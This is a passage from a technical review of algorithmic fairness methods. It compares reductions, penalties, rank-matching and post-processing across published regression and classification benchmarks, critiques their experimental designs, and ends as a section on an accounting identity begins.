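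In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) compare their method with "Reduction", which they attribute to Agarwal and colleagues. They ran Reduction on networks with two hidden layers using FairTorch, a PyTorch library for fair training. This implementation minimises cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, plus a fixed weight times a regularisation term. They trained with 20 weights, from 0.5 to 500, to obtain different levels of fairness. Another of their baselines, "Reg", adds a weight times the squared gap between the groups' average predictions.

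Both baselines use fixed weights and return a single network. The study's "Reduction" baseline does not search for multipliers or mix models, so its results are evidence about a penalty, and the theorems about the exponentiated-gradient search do not apply to it. It offered the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on most of the four datasets, but on German Credit it could not bring disparity below 0.06, even with weights up to 500. Kim and colleagues measured that disparity as the average distance between the groups' score distributions, whereas the original reduction constrains approval rates at one cut-off. The German Credit result therefore does not show that the original search would miss its own target on the same data.

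## Comparisons on regression tasks

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) compares its own method with the penalty of Berk and colleagues, the constraint of Oneto and colleagues and the regression reduction of Agarwal and colleagues on five datasets. Its method leaves training unchanged and adjusts the finished scores by matching ranks across groups.

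### Matching ranks

Rank matching achieves demographic parity by giving the same new score to people who hold the same rank within their own groups:

1. Train any regression model on labelled data.
2. Score a further sample of people from each group, whose labels are not needed. Add a tiny amount of random noise to break ties, split each group's scores into two halves and sort both.
3. For a new applicant, use one half to find the share of their own group that scores lower.
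4. Use the other half to look up the score at that rank in every group.
5. Average these scores, weighting each group by its share of the population.

Suppose group $a$ makes up 60% of applicants and group $b$ 40%. The model gives an applicant from group $b$ a score of 0.50, which is higher than the scores of 70% of that group. In group $a$, the score at the same rank is 0.70. The applicant's new score is $0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.62$. An applicant from group $a$ who scored 0.70 has the same rank, so their new score is also 0.62. The adjustment never reverses the order of two applicants in the same group.

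In symbols, if $F_s$ gives a score's rank in group $s$, $Q_s$ gives the score at a rank, and $p_s$ is the group's share, the new score is

$$g(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f(x,s))\big).$$

Chzhen and colleagues prove that if $f$ is the best possible predictor and its scores are continuous, no predictor that satisfies parity has a lower mean squared error than the one that replaces scores of equal rank in the two groups with their weighted average. Pairing equal ranks moves the scores as little as possible, and the weighted average is the common value with the lowest squared distance from both scores. The resulting distribution is a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions.

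The fairness guarantee holds for any model and any data. It bounds the expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between two groups by $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller group's unlabelled sample. The bound is 0.30 with 400 people and 0.03 with 40,000.

The method has two practical drawbacks. The bank must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and it cannot set a tolerance for disparity, because the method always targets full parity.

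### Results on five datasets

The datasets are Communities and Crime, Law School, a survey of young Americans (NLSY), records of 649 Portuguese secondary-school students, and records of the 5,000 Genoa students that Oneto and colleagues used in their experiments. The target is a grade or grade average in all but Communities and Crime. The protected attribute is race in the first three datasets and gender in the last two.

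Chzhen and colleagues split each dataset 30 times into 70% training and 30% test data. They ran Berk's penalty only with linear models, Oneto's constraint with linear and kernel models, and Agarwal's reduction only with random forests, which average many decision trees. Each table cell gives the mean squared error, then the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the groups.

| Model and method | Crime | Law School | NLSY | Students | University |
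|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unconstrained | 0.033, 0.55 | 0.107, 0.15 | 0.153, 0.73 | 4.77, 0.50 | 2.24, 0.14 |
| Linear, Berk | 0.037, 0.16 | 0.121, 0.10 | 0.189, 0.49 | 5.28, 0.32 | 2.43, 0.05 |
| Linear, Oneto | 0.037, 0.14 | 0.112, 0.07 | 0.156, 0.50 | 5.02, 0.23 | 2.44, 0.05 |
| Linear, rank matching | 0.041, 0.12 | 0.141, 0.02 | 0.203, 0.09 | 5.62, 0.04 | 2.98, 0.02 |
| Kernel, unconstrained | 0.024, 0.52 | 0.040, 0.09 | 0.061, 0.58 | 3.85, 0.47 | 1.43, 0.10 |
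| Kernel, Oneto | 0.028, 0.19 | 0.046, 0.05 | 0.066, 0.06 | 4.07, 0.18 | 1.46, 0.04 |
| Kernel, rank matching | 0.034, 0.09 | 0.056, 0.01 | 0.081, 0.03 | 4.46, 0.03 | 1.71, 0.02 |
| Forest, unconstrained | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.055, 0.55 | 3.59, 0.45 | 1.31, 0.10 |
| Forest, Agarwal | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.065, 0.07 | 3.87, 0.07 | 1.40, 0.02 |
| Forest, rank matching | 0.033, 0.08 | 0.064, 0.02 | 0.070, 0.03 | 4.18, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

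With the same learner, rank matching had lower disparity and higher error than the three older methods in all 20 comparisons. With random forests, its error was on average about 13% higher than the reduction's, and its disparity was 53% lower. The largest contrast was with linear models on NLSY, where its error was 30% higher and its disparity 82% lower than with Oneto's constraint.

In *Fair regression with Wasserstein barycenters* (NeurIPS 2020), Chzhen and colleagues argue that the relative gain in fairness outweighs the relative loss of accuracy. One of the conference reviewers considered this irrelevant, since parity is bound to reduce accuracy. Comparing percentages does not show whether another method could reach the same disparity with a lower error, which is the question that matters.

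### Scoring methods on a target they do not have

The table reports disparity over whole groups, regardless of people's true outcomes. Rank matching and Agarwal's reduction target this quantity. Berk's penalty and Oneto's constraint instead compare people with similar true outcomes.

A model can satisfy a constraint on people with similar outcomes and still have a large Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Suppose violent crime rates are either 0.1 or 0.5, and the higher rate occurs in 60% of communities in one group and 10% in the other. The groups then average 0.34 and 0.14, close to the real averages of 0.35 and 0.13 in the crime data. A perfect predictor treats communities with the same crime rate identically, so it satisfies the constraint, but its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.5. A developer who wanted equal treatment at equal outcomes would consider this model a success, but in the table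 it would look almost as unfair as an unconstrained one.

The effect of this on Oneto's results depends on the number of outcome bins, which Chzhen and colleagues do not state. With a single bin, the constraint no longer depends on outcomes, so it is closer to parity.

Do and colleagues' experiments had the opposite bias because they scored the parity reduction on people with the same outcome. Each family therefore looks better when the measure is close to its own target, and neither study shows which training technique better enforces a given definition. A fair test would give both families the same constraint and learner, and a range of tolerances.

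### Different learners

Agarwal's reduction is never tested with the same learner as Berk's penalty or Oneto's constraint. On the student data, the reduction uses a forest and has an error of 3.87, while Berk's penalty uses a linear model and has an error of 5.28. Without a fairness constraint, the forest's error is 3.59 and the linear model's is 4.77, so most of the difference between the two methods comes from the learner.

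It helps to compare each method with the unconstrained version of its own learner:

| | Kernel, Oneto: error | Kernel, Oneto: disparity | Forest, Agarwal: error | Forest, Agarwal: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | +17% | −63% | +45% | −71% |
| Law School | +15% | −44% | +9% | −64% |
| NLSY | +8% | −90% | +18% | −87% |
| Students | +6% | −62% | +8% | −84% |
| University | +2% | −60% | +7% | −80% |

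The reduction removed more disparity and added less error on Law School, and Oneto's constraint did both on NLSY. On the other three datasets, the reduction removed more disparity but also added more error. Neither method is better overall on these figures. The figures also still depend partly on the learner, because a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose.

The effect of a constraint can depend heavily on the learner. On NLSY, Oneto's constraint left a disparity of 0.50 with a linear model but only 0.06 with a kernel model. The weak linear result is therefore poor evidence of how well the constraint itself works.

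The linear models may also have fitted badly. Grade averages in NLSY run from 0 to 1. If they were spread evenly over that range, predicting the average for everybody would give a mean squared error of 0.083. Grades usually cluster more tightly, which would make that error even lower. Plain linear regression had an error of 0.153 on NLSY and 0.107 on Law School. Berk's penalty appears only with these linear models, so its results on the two datasets are weak evidence.

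### One setting per method

The table gives one pair of error and disparity values for each method, although varying a penalty weight or tolerance can produce a whole curve. Another reviewer asked how readers could know that no point on the competitors' curves has both lower error and lower disparity than rank matching. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer told Chzhen and colleagues to discuss why they had not provided such a curve.

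The tuning rule strengthens this objection. Chzhen and colleagues shortlisted the settings whose cross-validation error was within 10% of the lowest, then picked the one with the least disparity. If the penalty weight was among those settings, the rule excluded fairer models with much higher error. Rank matching had no such limit because it is designed to achieve full parity regardless of error. On NLSY, the linear model with Oneto's constraint had an error only 2% above the unconstrained model's. A stricter setting might have removed far more disparity while keeping the error below rank matching's 0.203. Chzhen and colleagues list the regularisation values they tried but no penalty weights or fairness tolerances, so it is unclear how far each method could trade error for fairness.

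### Disparities too small for the test sets

Even a perfectly fair model shows some disparity on a finite test set, because two random samples from one distribution never match exactly. For two groups of sizes $n$ and $m$, the expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is approximately

$$0.87\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}.$$

Each crime test set has about 598 communities, split almost equally between the groups, so the expected distance under exact parity is 0.07. Rank matching with random forests reached 0.08, which is hard to distinguish from exact parity. The reduction's distance of 0.13 is clearly higher.

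The Portuguese test sets contain only about 195 students, so chance alone should produce a distance of about 0.12. Yet the table gives 0.02 to 0.04 for rank matching and 0.07 for the reduction. The university data has 1,500 test records, so the expected distance is at least 0.045, but both methods have distances of 0.02 or less with random forests.

Calibrating the ranks with the test records' features could explain the values for rank matching, but not those for the reduction. Whatever the cause, the smallest disparities in the table are not reliable estimates of how these models would treat new people. Claims such as "half the disparity" are particularly doubtful when they compare 0.02 with 0.01.

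### The unavoidable error

Parity itself causes some of rank matching's extra error. *Costs and Benefits of Wasserstein Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves a lower bound on the error of any predictor that satisfies parity. When the moments of the outcome, such as its average, differ between groups, the predictor must make a large error in at least one group.

In the crime data, the average outcomes in the two groups are 0.35 and 0.13, but parity requires the average prediction to be the same in both. A common average of 0.24 is off by 0.11 in each group, and any other value is further off in one of them. The mean squared error must therefore be at least $0.11^2$, or about 0.012, in at least one group.

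The same calculation gives the minimum increase over the best possible predictor. That predictor averages 0.35 in one group and 0.13 in the other, so changing it to satisfy parity adds at least

$$p_1p_2(0.35 - 0.13)^2 \approx 0.012$$

to the overall error. If the unconstrained forest, with an error of 0.020, is close to the best predictor, full parity needs an error of at least 0.032. Rank matching had 0.033. The reduction's lower error of 0.029 would then be possible only because it left part of the gap in place.

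Despite these problems, neither sampling error nor tuning can explain most of the drop in disparity on the crime data and NLSY in the 2020 results, because the initial disparities were so large. The results also support rank matching as a strong choice for an institution that wants full parity and is allowed to use the protected attribute for each decision. With linear models, Oneto's constraint had lower error and lower disparity than Berk's penalty on the Law School and Portuguese student data, and the two were close on the crime and university data. The results do not show whether reductions are better or worse than convex methods for regression.

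### A second method with the same baselines

*Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration*, by the same researchers (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues), tests another way of adjusting scores. Its results for the older methods are identical to those in the table, so it is not an independent replication.

The recalibration method limits predictions to a grid, as Agarwal's regression reduction does, but it trains the regression model only once. It then uses unlabelled data to find a positive or negative adjustment for every grid score in each group. Each person receives the grid score that best combines closeness to the original prediction with their group's adjustment for that score. Finding the adjustments is a convex problem, so the method avoids the reduction's repeated training.

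With random forests, its results were closer to the reduction's than rank matching's were:

| | Agarwal's reduction | Recalibration | Rank matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.031, 0.09 | 0.033, 0.08 |
| Law School | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.061, 0.03 | 0.064, 0.02 |
| NLSY | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.064, 0.05 | 0.070, 0.03 |
| Students | 3.87, 0.07 | 3.93, 0.05 | 4.18, 0.02 |
| University | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.41, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

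On average, recalibration had about 6% more error than the reduction and about a quarter less disparity. On NLSY it was slightly better than the reduction on both measures, although the difference in error is far smaller than the variation between splits. With linear models on the crime data, recalibration had higher disparity than two other methods, at 0.22 compared with 0.14 for Oneto's constraint and 0.16 for Berk's penalty.

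### Adjusting scores without knowing the group

Rank matching cannot work when the law or missing data prevents a bank from using an applicant's group. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) instead uses the estimated probability that a person belongs to each group, given their features. The bank trains one model for this probability and another for the expected outcome, then learns multipliers from unlabelled records, which can arrive one at a time and need not be stored.

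For a person with features $x$, the method gives each grid score $y$ the value

$$v(y) = \sum_s \lambda_{y,s}\left(1 - \frac{P[A=s \mid x]}{p_s}\right) - \big(E[Y \mid x] - y\big)^2,$$

where the net multiplier $\lambda_{y,s}$ is positive if group $s$ would otherwise receive the score $y$ too often. It then draws a score at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta v(y)}$.

Suppose an applicant's expected outcome is 0.55, so the scores 0.5 and 0.6 are equally accurate. Group $a$ makes up 60% of the population and has a net multiplier of 0.01 at the score 0.6, and all other multipliers are zero. If the applicant has a 90% chance of belonging to group $a$, the factor in parentheses is $1 - 0.9/0.6 = -0.5$, and the value of the score 0.6 falls by 0.005. With $\beta = 1000$, the applicant is less than 1% as likely to receive 0.6 as 0.5. If the chance is instead 30%, the factor is $+0.5$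 and 0.6 is the more likely score.

The parameter $\beta$ controls how random the predictions are. With $\beta = 100$, the first applicant would be 61% as likely to receive 0.6 as 0.5. A small $\beta$ makes the multipliers easier to find but increases the error. With $2L+1$ grid scores, the increase is at most $\ln(2L+1)/\beta$. For 41 scores and $\beta = 1000$, this bound is 0.0037, about a tenth of the errors in the crime data.

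The theory for this method covers the whole procedure better than the theory for the regression reduction, which assumes an exact oracle. If the two initial models are accurate, the excess disparity and excess error both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ unlabelled records. However, like the reduction's mixture, the method can give different scores to two people with identical files.

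### Parity at selected cut-offs

To enforce their localized version of parity, Charpentier and colleagues also adjust a trained model's scores with multipliers computed from unlabelled data, but their method requires knowing each person's group at prediction time. The user can set the share of each group that scores below a threshold, match each group's share to the overall population's at several thresholds, or enforce parity across a range of scores.

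They compared these options with an unconstrained model and with parity on the full grid, but not with the methods of Berk, Oneto or Agarwal. They ran 30 simulations, each with 4,000 synthetic records. Outcomes in group $B$ were higher by 15 points plus an amount that depended on one feature. The average difference was about 32 points before they clipped outcomes and predictions to between −100 and 100. The base model was a decision tree. They also ran a boosted-tree model on the crime data, with 60% of communities for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.

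In the published plots, parity at three thresholds reduced the differences there and constrained the rest of the distribution less, while full parity made the distributions nearly identical but distorted the predictions much more. The design makes the direction of this result almost automatic, since a model with fewer constraints can stay closer to the original. The result also doesn't measure accuracy directly, because Charpentier and colleagues define the price of fairness as the distance from the unconstrained predictions, not from people's actual outcomes.

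The grid was much finer than their theory recommends. The bound on excess disparity contains the term $K^2/N$ for $K$ grid scores and $N$ unlabelled records, and they suggest setting $K$ to about $N^{1/3}$. Even if all 4,000 synthetic records were available for calibration, this would give about 16 scores. The experiments used 201, which makes $K^2/N$ at least 10. Since disparity can never exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing at this setting, and the evidence that the method works there comes only from the plots.

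### Other kinds of regression

Squared error is unsuitable for some tasks, such as predicting a count or a high quantile of crime rates. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends rank matching to many other losses. The method keeps each person's rank within their group but learns the common score for each rank from the data.

The best common score depends on the loss. Suppose the people at one rank have predicted outcomes of 0.70 in group $a$, which makes up 60% of the population, and 0.50 in group $b$. Under squared error, the best common score is the weighted average, 0.62. Under absolute error, it is 0.70, the larger group's value, if the outcomes contain almost no random noise. In general, the best score under absolute error has no simple formula, and it is not the weighted average that rank matching uses.

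The procedure first trains an ordinary model for each group and converts each prediction into a rank between 0 and 1 within that group. It then pools the groups and fits one non-decreasing curve from rank to outcome, using whatever loss the task requires. Ranks have the same distribution in every group, so any such curve satisfies parity and the second step needs no fairness constraint.

Feng and colleagues tested the procedure on three tasks:

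| Data | Task | Groups | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 records | 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of crime rates | Four, by predominant race | Plain quantile regression and an earlier fair method |
| Survey of older Americans, 12,766 records | Number of daily activities that require help | Married or partnered, and not married | Plain Poisson regression |
| Simulation, 500 training records | Outcome with extreme errors | Two, differing by 1 or 5 points | Plain robust regression |

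On the crime data, the new method had a lower quantile loss than the earlier fair method of Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), while keeping disparity low. The earlier method selects the fair predictor closest in squared distance to an unconstrained quantile model, so it does not minimise the quantile loss used in the comparison. It also estimates a separate distribution for each group, which is unstable when a group is small. On the other two tasks, the new method reduced disparity compared with the plain models. In the simulation, the loss rose more when the groups differed by 5 points than when they differed by 1.

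Feng and colleagues report these results in plots over 100 or 200 repetitions, without tables of values. When they fitted smooth curves, they first kept the settings with the lowest disparities and then chose the most accurate of them. Chzhen and colleagues (2020) used the opposite order, so disparities from the two studies would not be comparable even on the same data.

They criticise Agarwal's reduction, which they did not run, because its grid introduces an approximation error and needs tuning. The approximation error is probably a minor drawback, since a 40-interval grid was accurate in the tests of Deza and colleagues.

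## Comparisons on classification tasks

Rank matching adjusted finished scores in the regression comparisons. Its simpler counterpart for yes/no decisions is post-processing that sets a separate cut-off or approval probability for each group. In a study of 11,000 models, this method matched or beat every training-time method tested, including the exponentiated-gradient reduction. However, it requires knowing each person's group at the time of decision, and the study did not test the convex penalties of Berk, Oneto and their colleagues.

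### Equalising error rates after training

In the original lending example, the bank approves 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group $a$, and 70% and 20% in group $b$. It can equalise both rates without retraining the model by randomly refusing one in eleven of the applicants the model approved in group $a$, and randomly approving one in eleven of those it refused in group $b$. The bank then approves 72.7% of repayers and 27.3% of defaulters in both groups. The error rises from 24% to 27.3%, the lowest possible under equalized odds if the bank knows only each applicant's group and the model's decision.

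Scores give the bank more options, because varying a group's cut-off moves the group along its ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, use these curves to enforce approximate equality. They choose a pair of rates for each group to minimise the total cost of errors, subject to no two groups differing by more than $r$ in either rate. This is a linear programme that usually takes a few seconds to solve. At $r = 0$ all groups must share the same pair of rates, which may require random decisions. In one of their examples, setting $r = 0.05$ made randomisation unnecessary.

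### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes in past comparisons made post-processing look worse than it is. Some studies compared methods with different base models, so a method could win because its base model was more accurate. Many also applied post-processing with exact equality while the competing methods left some disparity, which allowed those methods a lower error. For example, the 2018 experiments by Agarwal and colleagues showed post-processing as a single point near zero disparity.

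Relaxed post-processing corrects the second error, and a step called unprocessing corrects the first. Unprocessing takes the scores of a fairness-constrained model and picks the group cut-offs that maximise accuracy with no fairness limit. Suppose model A is 80% accurate with a disparity of 0.30, and a constrained model B is 77% accurate with a disparity of 0.05, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 79%, A has the better scores. Cruz and Hardt hypothesise that A will also beat B after post-processing to a disparity of 0.05. Logic alone doesn't guarantee this, so they tested it.

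They compared 20 combinations of learner and fairness method:

| Method | Learners | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | Boosted trees, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
| Correlation remover (changes the features) | The same four | 4 |
| Learned fair representations (changes the features) | The same four | 4 |
| Exponentiated-gradient reduction | The same four | 4 |
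| Grid-search reduction | All except the neural network | 3 |
| FairGBM (boosting with fairness constraints) | Boosted trees | 1 |

Fifty random sets of hyperparameters for each combination gave 1,000 models per scenario. The 11 scenarios were five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS) with four racial groups, the same five tasks with only Black and white people, and a medical survey with three groups. The six datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million records.

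In every scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and selected the most accurate one. They then post-processed this single model to a range of tolerances and compared the results with all the original models on test data.

Among the methods that change the data or the training, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs when used with boosted trees. Learned fair representations could reach low disparity, but with a large loss of accuracy. The post-processed model matched or beat all of them at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. This also held when the comparison included only boosted trees, so the result does not depend on comparing a strong learner with weak ones.

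Hardt, Price and Srebro gave a theoretical reason for this in 2016. If a model's scores are close to the best possible in squared error, post-processing them gives nearly the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds. Boosted trees probably produce such scores on large tables of survey data.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate scores on the income and public health insurance tasks. On the commuting and employment tasks, the most accurate scores came from boosted trees combined with the correlation remover, and on the task about changes of address, they came from boosted trees with the grid-search reduction. A fairness method can therefore still help find better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the additional computation of some fairness methods may explain such gains.

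The study covers only tabular data and equalized odds, and its confidence intervals were wide on the medical survey, the smallest dataset. Theory gives some reason to expect similar results for other fairness measures, since Wilms and Heitz found that the best rules for many of them apply group-specific cut-offs to the true probabilities.

### When adjusting the output is not enough

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) proved that correcting a trained predictor can be far from optimal. For example, suppose half of all applicants repay. Membership of group $a$ matches repayment 95% of the time, and a clean payment record matches it 90% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, group and payment record are independent.

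The most accurate yes/no classifier approves everyone in group $a$ and nobody in group $b$, with an error of 5%. Its decisions depend only on an applicant's group, so post-processing can only set one approval probability for each group. Equalized odds requires the two probabilities to be equal, which makes the decisions no better than a coin toss. Yet approving everyone with a clean record satisfies equalized odds with an error of only 10%.

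The problem disappears if the bank keeps accurate probabilities. In group $a$, the chance of repayment is 0.99 with a clean record and 0.68 without one. In group $b$, the chances are 0.32 and 0.01. The bank can therefore approve exactly the people with clean records by using cut-offs of 0.8 for group $a$ and 0.2 for group $b$.

Setting group cut-offs after training can do worse than training with a fairness constraint if the model class is too limited. If a model may use only one feature, ordinary training picks group membership. Everyone in a group then gets the same score, so no group cut-off can separate applicants with clean payment records from the others. Training with an equalized-odds constraint would pick the payment record instead.

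Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of learning. They also argue that learning the best predictor under equalized odds is computationally intractable, and propose a weaker condition, based on second moments such as covariances, that makes learning tractable. Cruz and Hardt found no such cases among their 11,000 models. Such cases may be more common among simple models or models trained on small datasets, whose scores are further from the true probabilities.

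### The need for group data

A bank that cannot use group data for decisions cannot adopt Cruz and Hardt's best method, however well it performs. Besides the legal obstacle, requiring sensitive information for every prediction raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible in practice, as Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) note in *ABCFair*.

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) shows that ordinary post-processing does not guarantee equalized odds for the true groups when the learner has only a privatised, and therefore unreliable, version of the group attribute.

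Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of the applicants in group $a$ who would repay a loan and 60% of those in group $b$, and the two groups have equal numbers of these repayers. To protect privacy, the bank's records show the wrong group for a random quarter of people, so the approval rates in the recorded groups are 75% and 65%. The bank closes this gap by approving 29% of the refused repayers recorded in group $b$. The true rates are then 81% in group $a$ and 69% in group $b$, so about 13 of the original 20 percentage points remain.

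The remedy in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* first trains a predictor that does not use the noisy attribute, which makes it possible to estimate the true groups' error rates. It then solves a modified linear programme that equalises those estimated rates.

### Training cost

In Cruz and Hardt's main experiments, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as its base model, boosted trees. Across their datasets, the two reductions took between 10 and 100 times as long as the base model. FairGBM added relatively little time, and the methods that change the data took the same order of magnitude of time as ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt allocated 64 GB of memory to each reduction job and at least 16 GB to each of the other jobs.

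The difference grows when a bank compares several tolerances. Post-processing reuses the same scores and solves a small linear programme for each tolerance, whereas exponentiated gradient has to repeat its search.

### Penalties in the Fair Fairness Benchmark

*FFB*, the Fair Fairness Benchmark (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), compared penalties with adversarial methods, in which a second model tries to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output or internal representation. Its 45,079 experiments covered tables, images and text, but did not include reductions or post-processing.

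A penalty on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, gave the best overall trade-off. With linear kernels, HSIC is the squared covariance, so it measures the same dependence that Zafar and colleagues constrain. With more flexible kernels, it also detects differences in the spread and shape of the groups' score distributions. This may explain why it did better than the benchmark's gap penalties, which are smooth stand-ins for differences in group rates. One of the main disparity measures was the area between the groups' cumulative score distributions, which also favours a penalty on the whole distribution. The HSIC penalty had its clearest advantage on tabular data and did worse on images.

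For most methods, a larger penalty weight reliably reduced disparity. Adversarial debiasing was the exception, with results scattered across the plots.

Disparity was much less stable than accuracy. Over ten runs on German Credit, an ordinary model's accuracy averaged 75.2% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, while its gap in selection rates by age averaged 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 6.0. One run on such a small dataset is weak evidence of which method is fairer. Disparity also fluctuated during training on both tabular and image data. Han and colleagues got more stable results by dividing the learning rate by ten every 50 steps and stopping once it fell below 0.00001.

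They advise against using several popular datasets, including three of the five ACS tasks, because ordinary models show little or inconsistent disparity on them. On the change-of-address task, for example, the gap in selection rates between men and women was only 0.2 percentage points. Cruz and Hardt similarly found that with two racial groups, the most accurate model's error-rate gap on the address and employment tasks was already below one percentage point, which leaves little for a fairness method to reduce.

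### Reductions, penalties and cut-offs in one benchmark

Defrance and colleagues tested all three approaches on the same data in their ABCFair benchmark, which includes exponentiated gradient, three fairness penalties, group cut-offs and five other methods. The penalties are Prejudice Remover and two from fairret, a library of differentiable fairness terms. The main results, averaged over five random seeds, are for predicting public health insurance coverage.

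The benchmark measures disparity as the largest relative difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. In the original lending example, group $a$'s selection rate is 60% and the overall rate is 50%, so the disparity is 0.20. For each limit on disparity, the table gives the highest accuracy of any setting that met the limit under demographic parity. "Separate" compares groups within one attribute at a time, and "combined" compares intersections such as Black women.

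| Groups | Limit | Group cut-offs | Exponentiated gradient | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.10 | 77.5% | 49.6% | None met it |
| Separate | 0.30 | 78.3% | 72.3% | None met it |
| Separate | 0.50 | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| Combined | 0.50 | 78.3% | 72.3% | None met it |
| Combined | 0.75 | 78.8% | 72.3% | None met it |
| Combined | 1.00 | 78.8% | 72.3% | 78.6% |

Only group cut-offs and exponentiated gradient met the strict limits, and the cut-offs were far more accurate. Even at the strictest limit, requiring parity across separate attributes reduced accuracy by just over one percentage point from the unconstrained model's 78.8%.

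The ranking changed when Defrance and colleagues measured the disparity of average scores. One fairret penalty then met every limit with an AUC of 81.2%, the same as the unconstrained model's. Exponentiated gradient had an AUC of 65% to 71%, and group cut-offs were in a similar range, partly because yes/no outputs rank people poorly (see the discussion of randomised predictors). The penalties therefore did well at equalising average scores but often failed to equalise approval rates. Lohaus and colleagues found the same weakness in linear constraints.

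Exponentiated gradient's accuracy in this benchmark is suspiciously low. The loosest limit for separate attributes equals the unconstrained model's disparity, so the search could have returned a model with about 79% accuracy instead of 72.3%. At the strictest limit, it was less accurate than a rule that ignores all features and gives a few people a positive prediction at random. That rule would satisfy parity with an accuracy of roughly 63%, because about 63% of people in Han and colleagues' version of the data have the more common label. The base learner or the settings probably explain much of the loss. Cruz and Hardt, who tuned each combination with 50 random settings, found exponentiated gradient among the best training-time methods.

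ABCFair also includes a rare test of whether fairness reduces accuracy when accuracy is measured against better labels. Defrance and colleagues trained models on human guesses about the school performance of 856 students, then evaluated them on both the guesses and the students' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses but more accurate on the actual results, where the methods with the best conventional trade-offs did worse. The dataset is small, but the results show that an apparent loss of accuracy may partly be a loss of agreement with biased labels.

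*BiMi Sheets* argues that no general leaderboard can show which method is best, because each application needs its own definition of fairness and type of output. It also notes that researchers often test new methods only against a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019.

### Training on private synthetic data

A bank may have to train on artificial records because it cannot share its real ones. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect such data, usually by adding noise. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight fairness methods on artificial data with this protection. They used Adult, COMPAS, ACSIncome records from Utah and a simulated dataset, with three learners, 12 privacy levels and 20 random seeds.

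Exponentiated gradient consistently reduced disparity modestly while keeping accuracy close to that of an ordinary model trained on the same synthetic data. Grid search made almost no difference except in isolated cases. Post-processing gave the strongest results, especially the equalized-odds method and reject-option classification, which changes decisions for people near the cut-off.

To compare the approaches, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined performance $U$ (accuracy or F1) and disparity $m$ into one score, where lower is better:

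$$\sqrt{0.5\,(1-U)^2 + 0.5\,m^2}.$$

A model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.10 scores 0.158, and one with 78% accuracy and a gap of 0.02 scores 0.156. Under this score, losing two points of accuracy to remove eight points of disparity is a slight improvement.

Post-processing scored better than the reductions in 79.2% of 11,088 paired comparisons. Each comparison used the better of two methods on each side, which put the reductions at a disadvantage because grid search, one of their two methods, was rarely competitive. Tuning the reductions improved some results but did not change the overall ranking. The ranking also stayed the same when the post-processing methods used private synthetic records instead of real ones to set their adjustments.

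On the synthetic data, the fairness methods reduced the gap between groups in true positive rates by 12 percentage points on average and the gap in selection rates by 9 points, compared with ordinary training. But they increased the gap in accuracy by 2 points.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many datasets. Given a new table, they use its labelled rows as examples and make predictions in one pass. Kenfack and colleagues trained one, FairTFM, with an adversarial term that discourages it from encoding the protected attribute. FairTFM can make predictions for a new person without knowing their group.

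FairTFM was compared with exponentiated gradient reductions on income data from Alabama, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost as oracles. For gender, FairTFM matched or beat the reductions on equalized odds and equal opportunity. For race, it was competitive, particularly at low disparity. For age, the reductions had better accuracy-fairness trade-offs on equalized odds and equal opportunity, while FairTFM was competitive on demographic parity.

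The tolerance setting seems to have failed to control the permitted disparity in the study's XGBoost results on other datasets. If it failed here too, the reductions' curves cover only part of their possible range.

Across 120 ACS tasks, FairTFM was less accurate than the best ordinary foundation models. TabPFNv2.5, one of these models, had an average accuracy of 77.0% and a gap in selection rates of 0.121. FairTFM at a moderate fairness weight had an accuracy of 72.9% and a gap of 0.077. The comparison does not include separate cut-offs for each group applied to TabPFNv2.5's scores, an obvious competitor given Cruz and Hardt's findings. FairTFM's clearest advantage is for institutions that cannot use group data for decisions and do not want to train a constrained model for each task.

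### An accounting identity

Reducing one disparity often increases another. For yes/no outcomes, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) explains why with a simple equation. The equation holds for scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that, for example, 70% of all people with a score of 0.7 have a positive outcome. It also applies to any yes/no classifier if each decision is replaced by the share of positive outcomes among everyone who received it.

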